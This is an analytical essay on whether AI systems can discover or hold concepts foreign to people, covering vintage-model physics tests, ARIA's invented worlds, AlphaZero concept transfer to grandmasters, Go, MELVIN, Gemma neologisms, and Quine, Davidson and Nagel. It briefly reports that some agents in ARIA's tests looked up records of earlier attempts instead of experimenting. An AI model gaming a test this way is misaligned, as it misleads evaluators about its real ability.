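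*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from a theory of why language models make things up, and shows that under the theory's assumptions no learning algorithm can make discoveries. This result comes from assuming that the data give a learner almost no reason to prefer an unstated truth to the many unstated falsehoods. The paper then drops this assumption and allows for a small frontier of conjectures that the data favour but don't settle. Physics in 1911 surely had such a frontier. A model that explores it will also produce false conjectures, and the paper derives a limit on the ratio of discoveries to false conjectures.

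### Would a simulator be enough?

Zahavy proposes connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act, so that a model could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and see what happens. Ordinary video generators would not be enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in their training videos. His proposal suggests that the problem he has found is more a missing tool than an inability in principle. His argument, as he states it, would not apply to a language model with a good simulator.

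It's less clear that the simulator would give the model Einstein's idea. Suppose programmers build one from the physics of 1906, and a model uses it to compare a box accelerating through space with a box standing on the Earth. Dropped objects behave the same way in both, but when the model shines a beam of light across each box, the results differ. In the accelerating box, the floor rises while the light crosses, so the beam lands slightly lower on the far wall. In the box on the Earth, the beam goes straight across, because the programmers had no reason to make gravity bend light.

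Einstein concluded that the effects of gravity and acceleration don't differ, and that the physics of the day was wrong about light. A simulator built on that physics can show a model that objects move the same way in both cases, but the model has to infer from this match that the simulator is wrong about light. A simulated world learned from videos would not help much, since gravity bends light far too little for the effect to be visible in them.

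In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) agree with Zahavy that Einstein made his discovery by neither induction nor deduction, but they give a different account of what AI is missing. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI systems have made contributions of the first two kinds, but Shalyt and colleagues know of none of the third, which is the most likely to involve a new concept.

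Shalyt and colleagues think models lack top physicists' feeling for which unlikely idea deserves years of work. Creativity isn't the obstacle, in their view, because a large search can turn up any number of novel ideas. Physicists rarely write down how they choose between ideas, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would accept, whereas revolutionary work looks wrong to most experts at first. If they are right, a simulated lift would help little. They suggest giving models tools for exact algebra, so that the models can propose temporary axioms, work out the consequences and discard the axioms that fail.

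### Finding the laws of an invented world

Invented worlds avoid the problem of leaks because nobody has written about their laws. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA describes a test for which its staff programmed five small worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five rules that would be wrong on Earth, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it.

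A language model, working in several roles, was the researcher in these worlds. It explored, proposed hypotheses, chose one to test, ran the experiment and started again, for up to 24 hours. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the rules and GPT-5.5 found all but one. In the chemical world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

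These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, and it did not penalise wrong rules, so a model could gain by guessing freely. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, until ARIA blocked access to those records. Even so, the results are good evidence against the view that models can only repeat rules they have read.

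It is unclear whether the models needed new concepts. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of future training data, and a strange rule can still use familiar terms. For example, "Heat flows from cold things to hot ones" is false on Earth, but anyone who knows the words can understand it. A harder test would hide an unnamed quantity that no instrument measures directly, so that the model had to introduce it to explain the results, as density explains floating. ARIA says it is unsure whether models can invent new categories and invites ideas for experiments that would settle the question.

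The agents could also run as many experiments as their time allowed. In Zahavy's account, the available observations gave Einstein almost no reason to look for a new theory. Success in an invented world is therefore better evidence of skill at induction and experimental design than of the ability to make the jump to a new theory.

### New proofs and new concepts in mathematics

The most striking AI results of 2026 were in mathematics, and Shalyt and colleagues mention two of them. An OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is roughly that if a transformation given by polynomials can be undone near every point, then polynomials can undo it everywhere.

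Both results answer people's questions in terms that people had already defined. The first is an impressive combination of what different teachers knew. The second is more interesting here because its construction was opaque at first. Mathematicians later worked out why it succeeds and generalised it in geometric terms. If their explanation contains a new concept, it is hard to say whether the model or the mathematicians found it. The model may have used the concept without stating it, or it may have found only a working example, and people then found the concept.

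In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include new answers to old questions, such as a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

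A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but it doesn't show whether a manuscript contains a new concept. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean cannot detect when the axioms themselves should be replaced. Any proof may define new terms, but most are abbreviations that nobody needs again. Finding out whether a new term helps with other problems takes much longer than checking a proof.

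### What a pass or a failure would show

If a vintage model with no leaks of later knowledge arrived at general relativity, Zahavy would be wrong that a learner can't get there from text alone. The model would have formed at least one concept that all its teachers lacked. This would not show that models can form concepts people are unable to learn, because the test only works with concepts people have since acquired. A pass would also be stronger evidence if the model had made few attempts. If researchers searched ten thousand of its speculations about gravity and picked the one that resembled Einstein's, much of the credit would belong to them.

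A failure would be harder to interpret. The model might be too small, or its training text might be garbled or lack the German papers. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed, so a failure would not show that the model was worse than a good physicist. A failure would be more informative if the same model had already rediscovered several lesser ideas from after its cutoff.

Shalyt and colleagues consider what it would mean if AI systems passed historical tests and found simple theories in invented worlds but made no comparable advance in real physics. They think this would suggest that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test, and that better AI might not be enough.

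Researchers could make either result more informative by including plausible ideas that turned out to be false. Astronomers had good reasons to believe in the planet Vulcan, and a vintage model might well propose it. If the model defended Vulcan as confidently as it defended curved space, its success with curved space would look more like luck.

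## Finding a machine's own concepts and teaching them to people

Finding a concept that only a machine has is harder than testing a vintage model for general relativity, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. The most thorough attempt so far used chess, where programs play far better than people and strong players can check a program's ideas move by move.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, from the rules and its own games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for concepts missing from human play, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, who had all won a world championship title of some kind.

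### Searching AlphaZero

Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions while a search program explores lines of play (sequences of moves and replies) and chooses the most promising one.

Each layer of the network represents a position as a list of numbers. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 of them. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in such a layer, which is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

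To find these directions, Schut and colleagues first selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. Both versions came from late in its training and were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. They chose these positions because the disagreements were likely to involve something that only the stronger version had learned.

In each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero chose with a line that it considered and rejected. They looked for weights *v* that score the chosen line at least as high at every step:

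minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t ≤ T

zₜ⁺ is the pattern of numbers after *t* moves of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is the pattern at the same point in the rejected line, and T is the length of the line. The dot is the multiplying and adding described above. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, and keeping it small leaves most weights at zero. Schut and colleagues added conditions from rejected lines that branch off later. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

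Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 5, 2 and 7 in the chosen line and 1, 2 and 9 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 5 and 1. The weights 1, 3 and 0 also score the chosen line higher, by 11 to 7, but they add up to 4 instead of 1 without widening the gap, so the first set is better. Three zero weights would satisfy the condition as written and add up to 0, so a working program also has to rule them out, for example by requiring a minimum gap.

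Many directions found this way represent ideas that players already have, or fit only a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took each direction, collected other positions in which it favoured AlphaZero's chosen line, and used them to teach a student network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play but chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

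Students trained on examples of a concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken at least 10,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

The last filter removed ideas that could be rebuilt from human games as well as from AlphaZero's own. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and worked out the main directions in which each set varied. They tried to rebuild each candidate from the human directions and from the machine's. A candidate survived only if the machine's directions gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed a further 27.1%, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates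 passed both filters.

The second filter measures what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. An idea they understand but rarely get to use, perhaps because their opponents avoid it, could pass as new.

### A bishop's detour

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The only effect of the detour was to make Black push the pawn forward one square, which left Black's king with less shelter.

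A few moves later, in one of the lines AlphaZero examined, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points and the two pieces together 6. Players who give up a queen usually expect an immediate reward, such as checkmate, but here White keeps bringing out pieces, because the weakness around Black's king will last. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

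The researchers were surprised to see an old trick, provoking an opponent into moving a pawn, used to prepare such a slow sacrifice. In another puzzle for the same concept, White advances a pawn that shields its own king, which players learn not to do. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

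### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The table compares the published scores with those in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

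| Grandmaster | Before, published | After, published | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

The two versions agree except on the fourth grandmaster's final score. The published version gives 47%, which is seven of 15, while the preprint's 44% fits seven of 16. The published version still gives the improvement as 6 percentage points, although by its own figures it is 9. Both versions say that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the first set twice, because they saw it again with the answers. If so, they saw only about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

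Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each concept counts as one independent observation, the standard error is at least 0.32. The improvement would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker.

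The grandmasters might also have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The final puzzles could have been easier than the first ones, although random allocation makes a large difference less likely. After seeing AlphaZero's answers, the players could also have started looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this matters less for champions, who already look for unobvious moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles would have helped to settle the question, but it is hard to recruit enough world champions to form one.

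Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect sign of understanding. It can overstate what players understood. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed the finer points of the plan behind it. Agreement can also understate understanding, because in the final test grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, perhaps because they trusted their old habits more.

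### New concepts or new priorities

The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", but were familiar with most of the parts. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety early. AlphaZero gives less weight than they do to the king's safety and the number of pieces it has, and more to space and activity.

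Described this way, the difference between a grandmaster and AlphaZero is partly one of worldview, since both may have the concept of king safety but give it different importance. Schut and colleagues deliberately count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so their results may not involve new concepts in the narrower sense.

A combination of old ideas can still be a new concept if it picks out a kind of situation and supports conclusions about it, as density does by combining weight and volume. The trial tested whether grandmasters could find good moves, which is one sort of inference, but not whether they could sort positions by concept. A direct test would have the players group a mix of unlabelled positions from several concepts.

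If the grandmasters did acquire new concepts, those concepts were teachable. The players learned from examples, and the researchers said their own descriptions of the ideas were incomplete. With more study, someone might find a short definition for them, which would make them stateable.

### Human concepts without human teachers

AlphaZero also developed much of what people know about chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted simple formulas to predict human chess concepts from the numbers in AlphaZero's network, using up to 100,000 positions at a time. These concepts ranged from whether a player is in check to how safe a king is. Once AlphaZero had trained long enough, the formulas could predict many of these concepts well in new positions.

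A formula like this can show that the network contains the information, but not that AlphaZero uses it, so McGrath and colleagues also examined how its estimates of who would win depended on the pieces left on the board. The values it gave the pieces approached those in beginners' books after about 128,000 training steps. It learned the value of pieces first, and king safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important later.

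AlphaZero learned without being taught that a queen is worth more than a pawn, because knowing this helps any player win. Minds that face the same problem can therefore arrive at the same concepts independently, though they may take different routes. In recorded human games, players almost always started with the same move at first and came to use several over five centuries. AlphaZero began by trying every first move about equally and then narrowed its choice. Its preferences also differed between training runs. In a well-known opening, two runs strongly preferred one reply and two preferred another, and human experts consider the replies about equally good.

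McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report something similar in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They could use formulas to detect six human concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but in a deep layer the accuracy was usually only 50–65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

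Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers think in an alien way. That goes further than the evidence, because a network about to choose a move may just discard information it no longer needs. To show that something foreign has replaced the human concepts, researchers would have to find the replacement, as Schut and colleagues tried to do.

The chess studies are evidence that a machine can have concepts people lack and that people can learn at least some of them. But AlphaZero had no human teachers, so the studies don't show that a system trained on human writing forms such concepts.

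### Go players after 2017

The chess trial was brief, with four champions working through a few dozen puzzles. The evidence from Go covers many more players over several years, because a free program that used methods like AlphaZero's came out in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, after a total rise of about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

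Other things changed in those years as well, so Shin and colleagues looked at Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new program. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it much more likely that the program caused the improvement, though army life could have held players back in other ways too.

Players may have learned general ideas from the program or just memorised its moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a study that replayed three centuries of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would have chosen the same move. Agreement rose slowly until 2017 and steeply afterwards. Players could have been copying, especially in the opening, where positions recur often enough to memorise. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman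 AI* reports that Shin and colleagues also found much more innovation in openings played from 2018 to 2021. New moves were also associated with better decisions, which is harder to explain if players were only copying.

In this period, more Go players began to invade corners very early, at the point three lines in from both edges. Players had known the move for centuries but generally thought it premature. As in chess, people seem to have changed their view of when a familiar move is good. The new advice is easy to state, but knowing when to follow it takes practice, so what the players learned is probably partly stateable and partly teachable only through practice.

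### A physics experiment that looked like a mistake

In 2016, Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna published "Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments", which describes a program called MELVIN. The physicists wanted ways to produce entangled photons, particles of light whose measurement results agree more closely than the photons' separate properties could explain. MELVIN combined optical components such as crystals and mirrors at random, calculated what each arrangement would do, and stored the useful ones as parts for later designs.

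One of its designs produced complicated entangled states that the physicists hadn't told it how to make. Krenn told *Scientific American* that he first assumed the program had a bug. When he worked through the design, he recognised part of it from much simpler experiments of the early 1990s.

The design relies on crystals that occasionally turn one photon of laser light into a pair. Two such crystals stand in a row, so that a pair from the first passes through the second and leaves along the same two paths as a pair created in the second. The laser is so weak that usually at most one pair appears. If nothing about the pair reveals which crystal it came from, in quantum theory its state is a combination of both possibilities. If the first crystal produces pairs in which both photons vibrate horizontally, and the second produces pairs in which both vibrate vertically, the combination is an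 entangled pair, even though neither crystal produces entangled photons on its own.

Krenn, Armin Hochrainer, Mayukh Lahiri and Anton Zeilinger generalised the principle in "Entanglement by Path Identity" (2017) and wrote that they had discovered it by analysing a computer program's output. The concept was new, but physicists could define it in terms they already had. MELVIN led people to the concept, but it's doubtful that the program had it itself. The program found an arrangement that worked, and people figured out why and where else the principle would apply.

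### New words for language models

Of the systems in this section, language models are the ones people have taught most directly. In the paper that introduced the phrase "alien, but learnable", Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words to understand these models. If researchers call a pattern inside a model "sentiment", for example, they are more likely to assume that it matches the human concept. If they use a new word, they are more likely to remember to check. People can also combine a new word with others, as they combine "house" with "boat".

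Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that new words are unnecessary because a longer description in existing words will always do. They accept that this may be possible, but say it would be awkward to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This is a good reason to coin words, but it leaves open that the concepts behind them may be expressible in existing language. They also reject the idea that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve and converge with people, because a machine that can do what people can't will probably have more concepts that people lack.

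Adding a word to a model is technically simple. Researchers give the model one more token and train only the list of numbers that represents it, using examples of what the word should mean. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues had Google's model Gemma write several answers to each question and score them itself. They then trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, to name the qualities that Gemma scores highly.

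When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely *not* good. The second request could make Gemma refuse to give a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. The experiment therefore revealed something about Gemma's standards, but it is something a person can easily state.

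In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, using 2,100 examples of each. The model had never seen a definition of the words. To test a definition it gave, they used it in a request in place of the word and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the examples.

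On average, the words produced 92% of the intended change. Longer definitions, which a stronger model had summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%, and the first synonym Gemma gave produced only 25%. Gemma could therefore describe much of what it had learned, but it described some words less well than others. For a word that made it use "like" more often, the word produced the full change and the definition only 32% of it.

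A definition can score well without being accurate. The definition of the word for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words, leave sentences unfinished and make spelling mistakes. It scored 127%, meaning it produced more wrongness than the examples had, but a reader relying on it would not have learned that the word simply meant "incorrect". The test measures whether a definition has the right effect on the model, not whether it gives a person the right concept.

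In the oddest result, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose typical answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. This use of "lack" is foreign to people, but the concept is just brevity, and anyone can learn the connection from a one-sentence explanation.

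People had chosen most of the concepts in these experiments and could already state them. The closest to a machine's own was a word for answers that Gemini would score as more probable than a reference answer. People can state that rule but could hardly apply it by reading the answers. Gemma met the goal 67% of the time with the trained word and 28% with only five examples. The scores for definitions, however, come from the seven simpler concepts.

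The method also needs examples of a concept before it can make a word for it. If nobody has noticed the concept, someone would first have to find examples, perhaps with a search like the one Schut and colleagues ran on AlphaZero. Until researchers do that with a language model, these experiments are better evidence that people can talk to models about shared concepts than that models have concepts foreign to people.

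### What the search for teachable concepts leaves out

None of these cases reached the third grade of foreignness, an unlearnable concept, and the methods could hardly have found one. Schut and colleagues discarded every direction that didn't help their student network, and counted a lesson as a success only if a grandmaster improved. The 97.6% of directions they removed at the first stage must include many familiar ideas and flukes, but may also include real concepts that were too hard to learn from a small set of examples, which the filter does not separate from the rest.

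The student used in the filter was another version of AlphaZero, so the 13 concepts in the trial could have included one that people can't learn. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the concepts, but a lesson can fail for several reasons, and the trial can't distinguish between them.

The method also favours simple concepts. It looks for directions with few weights, so it would tend to miss concepts that depend on thousands of weak signs, which are the ones people are least likely to be able to learn. We therefore can't infer from the grandmasters' success what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

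To look for a concept people can't learn, researchers could keep directions that improve a strong student network's play even if a weak student network can't learn them. They could then try to teach these concepts to many expert players, using different methods over months instead of a few sessions. If every player failed to learn a concept that reliably helped machines, that would be some evidence that people can't learn it, though a better teacher might still succeed.

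## Whether minds without shared experience can translate each other

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess shared its rules and goal, so they could test what they had learned by playing. Two minds might have much less in common. If one had never seen, eaten or been afraid, it isn't obvious that either could work out what the other's words meant.

### How people manage

People seldom spell out everything they mean. When Alan mentions his "dogs" to Barbara, she may have to know that he means his feet. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain that such remarks succeed because people rely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and believe they share. They call adding to this common ground "grounding", a term that elsewhere means the connection between a word and a thing.

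The listener has to give some evidence of understanding, such as nodding, giving a relevant answer or continuing to pay attention. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure of the end of the question, so she says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". They need to understand each other only well enough for their purpose.

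Common ground grows as people talk. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had pairs of people talk about abstract figures that had no names. One speaker tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and his questioning tone invited his partner to suggest something better. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair who used 54 words on a figure the first time, 11 on the third trial and four on the sixth.

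A partner who had never heard of ice skating would have needed another description, but the pair could have found one by trial and error. A misunderstanding is worse if neither speaker notices it. Clark and Brennan quote an exchange in which a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. She can tell at once that she has to ask again. Kelli, the blind child, also revealed what she meant by "look" when she was told to look up and raised her hands. If a misunderstanding never affected anything the speakers said or did, they would have no reason to repair it.

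### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that conflicting translations could pass every test, and that there might be no fact about which one is right. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs by, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She can test this by asking "Gavagai?" whenever she sees a rabbit, and people will agree every time. But they would also agree if the word applied to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit, because these are present whenever a rabbit is.

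A passage quoted in *Quine’s Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* explains why a linguist translating an unfamiliar language chooses "rabbit" over "rabbit stage" or "rabbit part". She assumes the speakers are enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

A linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that to ask this, she must already have translated the local words for "the same as". A rival linguist could translate those words as "belongs to the same series as" and take the question to be about rabbit stages. Both translations would fit people's answers.

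Quine held that only people's dispositions to speak settle what their words mean, so when those dispositions leave a choice open, there is no correct answer. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he still maintained much later that the choice of "rabbit" has no objective basis. Someone could reject that conclusion, perhaps because they think something in the speaker's mind settles what she means, and still accept that the linguist couldn't discover her meaning from what people say.

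The linguist's guess is probably safe when the speaker is human, because the speaker has similar eyes and hands and may also want to eat the rabbit. It would be less safe with a neural network. A network that responded to every picture of a rabbit might be tracking the texture of fur, and testing it on a picture of a shaved rabbit could reveal that the label "rabbit" was wrong. The same test could not decide between Quine's rival translations, because they agree about shaved rabbits as well.

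### A lion that talks

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. He gave no argument, but shortly before the remark he described a country with entirely strange traditions, where a visitor may master the language and still not understand the people. So the remark is probably not about vocabulary. We might easily translate a lion's sentence as "the wind has changed" and still not know why he said it, or why the other lions then left, because their worldview, and especially their sense of what is relevant, would differ from ours.

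The remark seems too pessimistic about lions, which get hungry, protect their young and fight rivals, as people do. We could also ask a talking lion why the wind mattered. With a mind that never ate, slept or died, we would have fewer shared experiences to start from.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, denies that we can make sense of a wholly untranslatable worldview. He holds that languages share a conceptual scheme, or system of concepts, if they can be translated into one another. Speakers with a totally foreign scheme would then have a language we could not translate at all, and Davidson asks how we could tell that it was a language.

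Davidson questions whether an interpreter could help us with a language too remote from English for us to translate. Suppose Plutonian is such a language, but we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian. Davidson argues that we would have to know that a Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian correctly.

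Davidson also rejects the suggestion that a foreign scheme would be a set of largely true sentences that we can't translate, because, he argues, we don't understand truth apart from translation. To say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to use a sentence of our own, as in "*La neige est blanche* is true if and only if snow is white". The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate theory of truth to produce a sentence like this for every sentence of the language it covers.

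Davidson then considers how interpretation gets started. A ketch and a yawl are sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. If a ketch sails by and your friend admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the mast, or he may use the word differently from you. What he says depends on both what he believes and what he means, so you need to assume something about one to work out the other. Years of agreement with a friend help you do this, but with a complete stranger, Davidson thinks you can only begin by assuming that most of the sentences she accepts are true and matching them to the circumstances in which she accepts them.

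Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thinks we have to apply it, because to understand other people "we must count them right in most matters". Avramides (2025) agrees in *Charity Goes Deep*. If they are right, we could never be in a position to judge that someone's beliefs or concepts were radically different from ours. Apparent evidence that someone was wrong about nearly everything would be better evidence that we had mistranslated her, or that she wasn't speaking a language.

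Davidson's argument is more convincing about how translators must proceed than about what we could recognise as a language. Scholars are confident that Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, records a language, though nobody has deciphered it. Davidson could answer that someone may yet translate it, and that his argument concerns languages nobody could translate. But the example shows that we can have evidence of a language before we can translate it, and it is hard to see why that evidence would disappear if every attempt at translation failed.

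### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel, who used the example of bats to argue that some experiences are beyond our imagination, thought that Davidson's view made reality depend on what people like us could conceive. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand much about the world. Suppose they were the only people, and one of them suspected that there were truths nobody like her could grasp. She would be right, even if a neighbour told her that the idea made no sense. Nagel then imagines beings whose minds surpass ours as ours surpass those of the permanent nine-year-olds, and sees no reason why our position should be different.

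These people could rightly say that there may be concepts they will never have. If they lived among us, they could add a few facts, such as that engineers use some of these concepts to build bridges, but they could not say what the concepts were. So a general idea such as "something true" can apply to things a person cannot understand in detail.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel explains why Davidson's view is hard to believe but doesn't answer the arguments for it, such as Davidson's appeal to Tarski. He also thinks Davidson can accept most of what Nagel wants. He gives the example of a child who knows the rules of chess and asks why a player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows every word in the explanation but can't follow it, and tests suggest that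 she never will. Superior beings might likewise state truths that could be put into English but that no English speaker could understand.

On the definition used here, the child lacks a concept, although Edward says she doesn't, because she can't pick out the positions in which someone can force checkmate in four moves. Yet she has all the concepts needed to define those positions. A concept can therefore be possible to state but impossible to learn.

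### Total and partial foreignness

If Davidson is right, nobody could have good grounds for saying that a speaker's concepts were totally foreign. His argument still allows for a speaker who agrees with us about rabbits and the weather but has some concepts that we lack. He accepts that translation can fail in places, because the sentences we can translate show us where the gap is. But he thinks nothing could force us to call the gap a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. He observes that even Kuhn, who thought rival theories could not be fully translated into each other, described the old ones in modern language.

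On the definition of a concept used here, we can often tell a difference in belief from a difference in concepts by what it takes to remove it. If your friend has misjudged the mast, telling him so can be enough. But a man with red-green colour blindness may accept that one sock is red and the other green and still be unable to sort the next pair. Some cases will be unclear, since people often acquire beliefs and concepts together.

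Davidson's argument also applies only to minds that accept sentences as true. AlphaZero had no sentences, so the principle of charity could not have helped researchers find its concepts. They instead compared the moves it chose with the moves it rejected.

### Reaching a goal without a common language

Computer scientists have asked what two parties could achieve without understanding each other. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine a conversation between Alice, an extraterrestrial, and Bob, a human, who can exchange only strings of 0s and 1s. Without an interpreter to help them agree on rules for translation, they might swap "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "anticlockwise" and still have a conversation that seemed sensible to both. Juba and Sudan therefore ask whether Bob gets what he wants from the conversation.

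Bob wants answers to yes-or-no problems that are too hard for him. Juba and Sudan assume that Alice can solve them and that she is helpful, meaning that some possible partner could get the answers from her, whatever anyone had said to her before. They also require that Bob can check her answers. Even if he could not have found the answers himself, he may be able to check them by asking follow-up questions that would probably expose a false one.

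Bob tries the possible interpretations of Alice and discards those that fail his check. Juba and Sudan prove that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem outside the class, they prove that no method works with every helpful Alice if her language is sufficiently unknown.

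The search can be impractically slow. If it takes 20 binary digits to write down the right interpretation, Bob may have to try about a million interpretations. If it takes 100, he may have to try more than a million trillion trillion. Juba and Sudan show that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method can avoid this kind of growth in general.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the result to goals of any kind. In one example, a computer is connected to a printer whose format it doesn't know. The computer can try each format in turn and check what comes out, which Goldreich and colleagues call "try and check". If the computer can tell whether it is making progress, and the printer would work with some computer, then the printer will eventually work with this one. They don't recommend building such a system, because the proof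 only shows what is possible.

Critics complained that the method was inefficient. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) try to solve this by using beliefs that the two parties share, which is close to what Clark and Brennan mean by common ground. Strangers can in principle communicate without shared beliefs, but it may take more time than they have.

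Success of this kind doesn't require shared concepts. The computer gets its page printed without any information about ink, and two hunters who each used a different one of Quine's rival translations would catch the same number of rabbits. The method also depends on having a test. If Alice tried to tell Bob how salt tastes to her, he couldn't check whether he had understood.

### Translating whales without a dictionary

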